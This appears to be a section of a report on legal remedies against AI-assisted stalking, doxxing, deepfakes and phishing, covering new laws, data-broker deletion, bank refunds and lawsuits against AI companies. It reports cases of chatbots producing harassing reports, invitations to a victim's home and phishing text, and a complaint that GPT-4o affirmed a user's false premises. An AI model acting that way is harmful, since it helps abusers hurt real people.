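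New doxxing laws partly solve the problem of addresses already being public, because they focus on why someone published the information. Victims have been able to sue in Illinois since 2024 and in California since 2025. California allows damages of up to $30,000 even without proof of a specific financial loss. Australia made doxxing a crime in 2024, with a maximum sentence of six years in prison, or seven if the offender targets people for characteristics such as race or religion. US federal law also makes doxxing a crime, but it protects only certain groups, including federal officials, jurors and witnesses.

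Winning a lawsuit is worthwhile only if the defendant can pay. The online retailer eBay and three former executives agreed in 2026 to pay about $49 million to Ina and David Steiner, who ran a small publication about the company, plus $7 million in charitable commitments. Masnick describes the harassment behind the settlement on Techdirt's *cyberstalking* page. Few former partners have that much money. A victim who doesn't know the stalker's name must also first persuade a court to order phone or internet companies to reveal it.

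### Banning someone from AI

Courts have occasionally restricted offenders' access to AI. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports what was believed to be the first such restriction in England and Wales, imposed in February 2024. Anthony Dover, convicted of making more than 1,000 indecent images of children, may not use generative AI for text or images without permission. It was unclear from reports whether he had used AI in his crimes.

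On 13 April 2026, San Francisco judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account suspended until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The man's former girlfriend, who is suing OpenAI over his delusions, had asked for an order cutting off his access and making the company check for new accounts (*Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO*, 2026). He had been in custody after an arrest on four felony counts, including communicating a bomb threat, and a criminal court had just ordered his release for procedural reasons.

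The man wasn't a party to the case, so he had no chance to object. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), a post on a law blog, argues that the order raises serious free-speech concerns. OpenAI may close an account by choice, but a court order to do so restricts what the user can read and write. OpenAI cited *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. A short suspension is easier to defend than that law because it concerned one man and a specific danger, but he should at least have had a chance to respond.

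Courts have more freedom after a conviction. Jonathan Petersen of Wisconsin used fake social media accounts to harass a coworker who had rejected him. She got a restraining order in April 2022, and two months later he entered the shop where she worked with a knife and a BB gun that resembled a rifle. The trial judge made "no social media" a condition of his eventual release, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *COA approves ban on social media as condition of extended supervision* (2025). The state's supreme court unanimously upheld the condition in November 2026, The Madison Focal's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Social Media Ban for Convicted Stalker* (2026) reports. Justice Rebecca Dallet agreed but wrote that blanket bans "should be a last resort" and that courts may eventually have to define social media.

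A blanket ban on AI would be even harder to define, now that search engines and phones have it built in. It would also be hard to enforce against someone running a model on their own computer. A better condition would forbid using any software to contact the victim, collect information about her or make images of her. Darren Zhou's reported probation terms don't mention chatbots, which is reasonable in one respect, because his conversations with ChatGPT alerted the police.

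### New offences and higher penalties

The federal Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, made it a crime to publish fake sexual images of a real person without consent. James Strahler was the first person prosecuted under it, according to WHIO-TV's *Man accused of cyberstalking, creating AI-generated obscene material learns punishment* (2026). He was arrested on federal charges in June 2025, so the new offence could cover only the last few weeks of his campaign. The offence carries at most two years in prison per count when the victim is an adult. Most of his 15-year sentence must therefore rest on older offences, or on images of children.

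Two bills in Congress deal with AI-assisted fraud:

- The AI Fraud Deterrence Act would raise penalties for fraud committed with AI and make it a crime to impersonate federal officials with AI, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI fraud bill seeks to criminalize deepfakes of federal officials* (2025). The Lobby's *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* lists no action since the House sent it to the Judiciary Committee on 25 November 2025.
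- The AI Fraud Accountability Act would ban certain digital impersonations of an "identifiable or imaginary individual", as Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) puts it. The Senate version went to the Commerce Committee in March 2026, according to the U.S. Congress' *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026* (2026). Microsoft and AARP, which represents older Americans, support the bill.

Neither bill seems to have become law by early December 2026. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

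Biometric Update's *Congress moves to confront the rise of deepfake fraud* describes a growing concern in Washington that traditional fraud laws can't keep up with AI scams. Extending the law to cover imaginary people would fill a small gap, because wire fraud already applies to scams that use them. Longer prison sentences would probably achieve less, since wire fraud carries up to 20 years, or 30 if it affects a bank, and Sanchez got less than four.

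Few phishers go to prison. If one in 1,000 (an invented rate) served 47 months, the average punishment would be about a day and a half per phisher. Doubling either the sentence or the share imprisoned would raise that to about three days. Criminologists generally find that a higher chance of getting caught deters people more than a longer sentence.

### Who gets caught

Police who investigate a phishing email may find a false name, a rented server in one country and a money mule in another. Requests for evidence from abroad can take months, and some governments don't cooperate. A loss of a little over $1,000, the reported average, rarely justifies that much work. Investigators achieve more by pursuing organisers and the services they rent, as with EvilTokens, than by treating each email as a separate case.

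Stalkers also hide their identities. The U.S. Department of Justice notes that Florence's foreign email providers kept no identifying records and didn't respond to US legal requests. But most victims know their stalker, so police often have a suspect from the start. They can compare the messages with what the suspect knew and search the suspect's devices. This depends on an officer taking the first complaint seriously, which is less likely when each message looks harmless and the department has nobody trained to trace accounts.

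Legal action after the event also does more good in stalking cases than in mass phishing. A stalker keeps returning to the same victim, so an order or arrest can prevent the next message even if the case takes months. A phisher may have emptied the account before the victim notices, and sending one spammer to prison barely changes the number of emails that other people receive. A court can order a fraudster to repay the money, but there may be little left. By the time Sanchez was sentenced, he had converted much of the cryptocurrency into dollars and used the money for himself.

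## Legal duties of data brokers, platforms, banks and AI companies

Police may be unable to reach a phisher in another country, but they can usually reach the companies an attack passes through. The victim's bank could lose its licence, and the platform that hosts a fake nude has offices and money to pay fines. Lawmakers have therefore placed duties on such companies, on the principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The duties cover different parts of an attack, and some don't apply yet.

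| Law | Who must act | In force in December 2026? | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Delete Act | Data brokers | Yes, with deletions since August 2026 | Buying a home address |
| GDPR (EU and UK) | Almost any organisation holding personal data | Yes, since 2018 | Building a target profile |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Platforms | Yes, with removals since May 2026 | Keeping sexual images online |
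| UK Online Safety Act | Platforms and search services | Mostly, since 2025 | Keeping illegal posts online |
| UK reimbursement rule | Banks and payment firms | Yes, since October 2024 | Collecting the money |
| EU Payment Services Regulation | Banks, payment firms and platforms | Not yet applicable | Collecting the money |
| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | Banks, telecoms companies and platforms | Partly | Reaching victims and collecting the money |
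| EU AI Act's ban on manipulation | Suppliers and users of AI systems | Yes, since February 2025 | Openly selling AI built to deceive |
| US negligence and product liability law | AI companies | Yes, but largely untested | Misusing a commercial chatbot |

### One request to 600 data brokers

Under California's 2023 Delete Act, residents can ask all registered data brokers to delete their details with one request through a website called DROP, and the brokers must act on it. Residents previously had to contact each broker. According to CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency, the form takes less than ten minutes and reaches over 600 brokers (*DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?*, 2026). Contacting 600 brokers separately would take 100 hours at ten minutes each.

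DROP turns each person's details into hashes, strings of characters that are always the same for the same input. Brokers compare these with their own records, so they don't learn the details of people they have no records on. But a hash matches only if the details are identical. If a broker has Maria's old email address and she enters only her new one, the broker may not find her record. CalPrivacy says adding optional details can improve matching.

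Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to collect new deletion requests at least every 45 days. CalPrivacy then gives them 45 days to delete matching data, so a request could take about three months. JD Supra's *California's Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live* gives a 90-day deadline for acting on requests. Either way, someone who has just fled a stalker can't rely on DROP in the first few weeks. It helps in the longer term because brokers must keep a list of people who have asked for deletion, so that they don't collect and sell the same details again.

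*California DROP Enforcement Explained* (Safar, 2026) cites a report that Californians had made roughly 450,000 requests by August, equal to a little over 1% of the state's population. Only about 30% of brokers had begun processing them in the first week, but the rest may still have been complying, because brokers had 45 days to collect their first requests. The agency's review of the first 90 days, described in Manatt's *California's First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* (2026), should be more informative.

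Mondaq's *Is Your Business a Data Broker?* puts the penalty for ignoring a deletion request at $200 per day. A broker that left 5,000 matching requests unfulfilled for 45 days could owe $45 million, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *California's DROP Enforcement Phase Is Live* (2026). Brokers will also face independent audits from 2028.

Brokers don't have to delete information that the government makes public, which leaves a large gap in the law. A property record, for example, may still connect a homeowner's name to an address. DROP also has no effect on staff pages and club newsletters, where phishing software finds much of its material. DROP will therefore do more to stop a stranger buying someone's address than to stop tailored phishing.

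The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people broader rights. They can object to a company's use of their data, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. If the objection succeeds, they can have the data erased. Companies normally have a month to respond. But there is no single form for these requests, so people have to find out who holds their data and contact each company themselves, and a criminal who builds target profiles will ignore the request.

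The United States has no national equivalent of DROP. In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew a proposal to regulate many data brokers in the same way as credit-reporting agencies, and bills to create a national deletion system don't seem to have become law. A 2022 act named after Daniel Anderl, a judge's son whom a gunman killed at the family's home, bars brokers from selling federal judges' home addresses. Most stalking victims have no such protection under federal law.

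### Removing images within 48 hours

Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, platforms must let people request the removal of intimate images published without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Platforms must remove the image and any identical copies they know of within 48 hours of a valid request. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) gives the penalty as $53,088 per violation.

The duty took effect on 19 May 2026. The week before, the FTC (2026) wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, Reddit and X, to remind them of the deadline. Newsroom America (2026) reports that the agency sent warning letters to a dozen other websites. If a platform misses the 48-hour limit, the victim can report it to the FTC (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

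The act shortens the time an image stays online but doesn't make it harder to create another. A stalker with an image generator can post a new fake every day, and the victim has to find and report each one. The removal duty doesn't cover email services, and no platform can delete a picture saved on a colleague's phone. James Strahler sent his AI-made videos directly to a victim's co-workers, so a removal request would have come too late.

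Obvious fakes, such as those of Strahler's first victim, may fall outside the act, which defines a digital forgery as something a reasonable person couldn't distinguish from an authentic image. The act also gives platforms a reason to grant doubtful removal requests, including malicious ones, because they risk a fine for leaving an unlawful image online but aren't liable for removing a lawful one in good faith.

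Minnesota has tried to ban the tools that make such images. xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. Masnick (2026) strongly dislikes these apps but argues that the law is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. A narrower ban could make fakes harder to produce, though mainly for people who rely on commercial apps.

The US removal duty doesn't cover a fake profile that gives out a woman's address but contains no intimate images. Britain's broader Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and promptly remove any they know about, including content that amounts to stalking, harassment or fraud. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. But a moderator who sees only a single message, such as "You've changed your running route", can't tell that it is the fortieth in a month. A further duty on the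 largest platforms to prevent fraudulent advertising doesn't seem to be in force yet.

### When the bank has to repay

In authorised push payment fraud, a fraudster tricks someone into making a transfer. Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to reimburse most consumers who lose money this way, up to £85,000 per claim. The bank that sends the money and the bank that receives it each pay half. The regulator had proposed a cap of £415,000 but lowered it after the industry objected, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*. FF News reports that the lower cap still covers over 99% of claims.

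A bank can deduct up to £100 from a refund, unless the customer is vulnerable, and can refuse to refund customers who were grossly careless. Banks rejected 3% of claims for lack of care, according to FStech's *PSR reveals 88% of money lost to APP scams reimbursed*.

Before refunds became compulsory, they depended heavily on the customer's bank. Payment Expert (2026) reports that the largest banking groups returned 60% of losses overall, with a gap of 61 percentage points between the highest and lowest rates. The Payment Systems Regulator's (PSR) *One year on impact of APP reimbursement on victims* reports that in the first year of compulsory refunds, victims got back 88% of the money they claimed and firms settled 84% of claims within five days. The PSR (2026) reports that victims received £249.6 million in the year to March 2026.

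These figures cover only claims that fall under the rule. Across all authorised payment fraud, the share reimbursed rose from 54% to 65%, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026). The rule excludes international payments, most business payments and transfers to an account the victim controls. A romance-baiting victim who moves savings to their own cryptocurrency account and then sends the currency to a fake investment site may therefore have no claim under the rule. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that the regulator has scheduled a consultation for December 2026 on the gaps in reimbursement.

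### Do refunds prevent fraud or make people careless?

The argument for making banks liable is that they can do more than their customers to prevent fraud, but will do it only if fraud costs them money. Suppose a check costs 5p per payment and stops one £1,000 fraud in every 10,000 payments (these figures are invented). It prevents 10p of fraud per payment, so it is worth having. A bank that reimburses 30% of losses would save only 3p per payment, less than the check costs, while a bank that reimburses 89% would save 8.9p and so have a financial reason to use it.

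But if two banks split that 89% equally, the check saves each of them less than 4.5p, so neither would pay for it alone. A bank that already reimbursed nearly everyone may even have less at stake than before. The receiving bank, however, now has a strong reason to look for money mules among its own customers, which makes it harder for fraudsters to collect the money.

The early results support the argument. According to A&O Shearman, Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) found that losses had fallen by £73 million a year and that there were about 35,000 fewer scams. Firms with a history of high fraud improved most. The evaluation concludes that benefits exceeded costs in the short term, though some fraud may have moved to payments outside the rule.

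Frontier Economics' *Independent APP scams evaluation* covers only the first year. It draws no conclusions about long-running scams, because many victims hadn't reported them by December 2025, when the researchers collected the data. Chatbots that can keep up a friendship for weeks would be especially useful in those scams.

The evaluation found no significant sign that people who expect a refund stop checking whom they are paying, as opponents argue they will. FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week* describes a survey of over 1,500 adults in which reimbursed victims reported being more vigilant than before. That is weak evidence, because being defrauded is frightening even if the money comes back, and the objection also concerns people who have never been victims. The fall in scams is better evidence. Customers may have become slightly more careless, but not enough to offset whatever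 the banks did.

Customers also still stand to lose money. The most common cases in the survey were purchase scams under £200, and a £100 deduction would leave those victims bearing at least half the loss. The deduction matters less to someone about to send £20,000, but few people would choose to rely on a refund they might not get.

The EU's planned rules are narrower on refunds but also cover platforms. Under a deal reached in November 2025, banks will have to refund customers deceived by a fraudster posing as their bank. A platform that leaves fraudulent content online after a warning may have to compensate the bank. These rules won't apply before 2027.

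Australia passed its Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. Banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms will have to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, or face fines of around A$50 million. Victims get compensation only if a company failed in its duties. This gives customers more reason to be careful than the British rule does, but victims may struggle to show what a bank or platform did wrong. The duties apply to an industry only after the government designates it, and the framework doesn't seem to be fully operating yet.

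### Does the EU AI Act ban phishing?

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned several uses of AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Heiding and colleagues argue that AI phishing violates three of the bans.

One ban covers AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's decisions in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. A phishing system fits this description because it is built to deceive people, and its victims can lose a lot of money. The researchers also call the effect subliminal, because many volunteers felt that an email was legitimate but couldn't say why. That argument is less convincing, since many others said they trusted the email because of its personal details, but the ban covers deceptive techniques whether or not they are subliminal.

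Another ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to their age, disability or social or economic situation. It could apply to a system that offers fake loans to people in debt, but a student's interest in a research project is not really that kind of vulnerability. The researchers' third suggestion, the ban on recognising emotions at work or in education, probably doesn't apply. The act defines emotion recognition as using biometric data, such as a face or voice, and their software read web pages.

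Even where the ban applies, it will stop few criminals. Heiding and colleagues say that the same systems are used for honest marketing and that the EU's jurisdiction ends at its borders. Legally, the act can apply even to someone abroad who uses AI to produce emails for people in the EU, but a regulator still has to find that person. Someone already risking prison for fraud also has little reason to fear a fine. A stalker might claim the exemption for purely personal use, but a court could well refuse to apply it to a crime. The ban is more likely to deter a registered company from openly selling deceptive AI.

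Heiding and colleagues therefore want AI developers to be liable when their models enable prohibited practices. They also recommend compulsory tests before release, user identity checks and monitoring. Monitoring and identity checks would make it riskier to run a large campaign on a commercial service. But broad liability could make companies refuse honest requests that resemble fraudulent ones, and it would do little to stop criminals from using models they have already downloaded.

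### A stalking victim's case against OpenAI

The woman suing OpenAI over her former boyfriend's delusions relies mostly on long-established law. One of her claims is negligent entrustment, under which someone who lends a car to a driver they know is drunk can be liable for the crash. The complaint by Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI's software deactivated the man's account in August 2025 after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. Staff soon restored it, although it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion".

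In November she reported him to OpenAI by name and explained how he was using ChatGPT to harass her. She says the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no action. In January he texted her, "Who is going to kill you?"

This is probably her strongest claim, because it concerns what OpenAI did after it was warned, and she doesn't need to prove that the model was badly designed. OpenAI could reply that he would have stalked her anyway, and he certainly didn't need AI to send that text. She can answer that he couldn't have produced dozens of official-looking psychological reports without ChatGPT, at least not so quickly.

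She also claims that GPT-4o was a defective product because OpenAI had removed an earlier instruction to reject users' false premises. One safer design she suggests is a model that declines to characterise real, named people. That might have prevented the reports about her, but it could also prevent the model from helping someone who asks whether a partner's behaviour sounds abusive. A court would have to weigh that lost benefit against the danger.

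There is little precedent. A federal judge in Florida allowed a suit over a teenager's suicide to proceed against Character.AI, which makes chatbots with invented personalities. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions" in it. Under that distinction, ChatGPT's memory might count as design, while a report that gives a woman an integrity score of 26% looks more like expression. The parties settled before the court decided the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

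OpenAI is also defending a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it couldn't have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone. It would be harder for OpenAI to argue that it couldn't have known if the victim had written to the company herself. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes twelve other suits, now coordinated in San Francisco, which mostly concern psychological harm to users or their relatives. No court seems to have ruled on the merits of the stalking victim's claims yet. If she wins, AI companies will have a financial reason to investigate reports like hers, and stalkers will be more likely to lose their accounts.

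### Who is responsible for a chatbot's words?

US platforms have broad immunity for what their users post. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a court can't treat them as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), a federal appeals court applied this rule to a dating app. A man had used fake profiles to send hundreds of strangers to his former boyfriend's home and workplace, but the victim couldn't hold the app responsible.

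A chatbot writes its own sentences, so its maker may not be able to argue under Section 230 that someone else provided them. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, believes it doesn't protect AI output, Reason reports. Character.AI didn't use Section 230 as a defence in the suicide case, according to Fortune (2025).

James Florence's chatbots are harder to classify. He supplied the victim's address, but a model on someone else's platform added "Why don't you come over?" The platform might be immune from liability for the address but not for the invitation, although a court could decide that the model was only carrying out his instructions.

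Two rulings on Facebook advertisements for share scams show how much can depend on who wrote the text. The same judge decided both on 24 March 2026, as Goldman (2026) describes in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs said that Meta's own AI tool had generated some of the false statements, and the judge rejected the immunity defence at that stage. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements, and the judge dismissed the case.

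The *Bouck* plaintiffs lost in June anyway. Because they blamed Meta for false statements that led people to buy shares, the judge treated their case as a securities claim, which they couldn't bring under state law. When Section 230 doesn't protect a company from a lawsuit, the plaintiff still has to prove that the company acted unlawfully.

Someone who lost money to an AI-written phishing email would find it very difficult to sue the model's developer successfully. They would have to show which model wrote the email and why its developer should have recognised an ordinary-looking request as fraud, but the email doesn't include the attacker's account or instructions. Suing their own bank is easier if the law already makes the bank responsible for the loss, and in Britain most victims of payment fraud don't need to sue.
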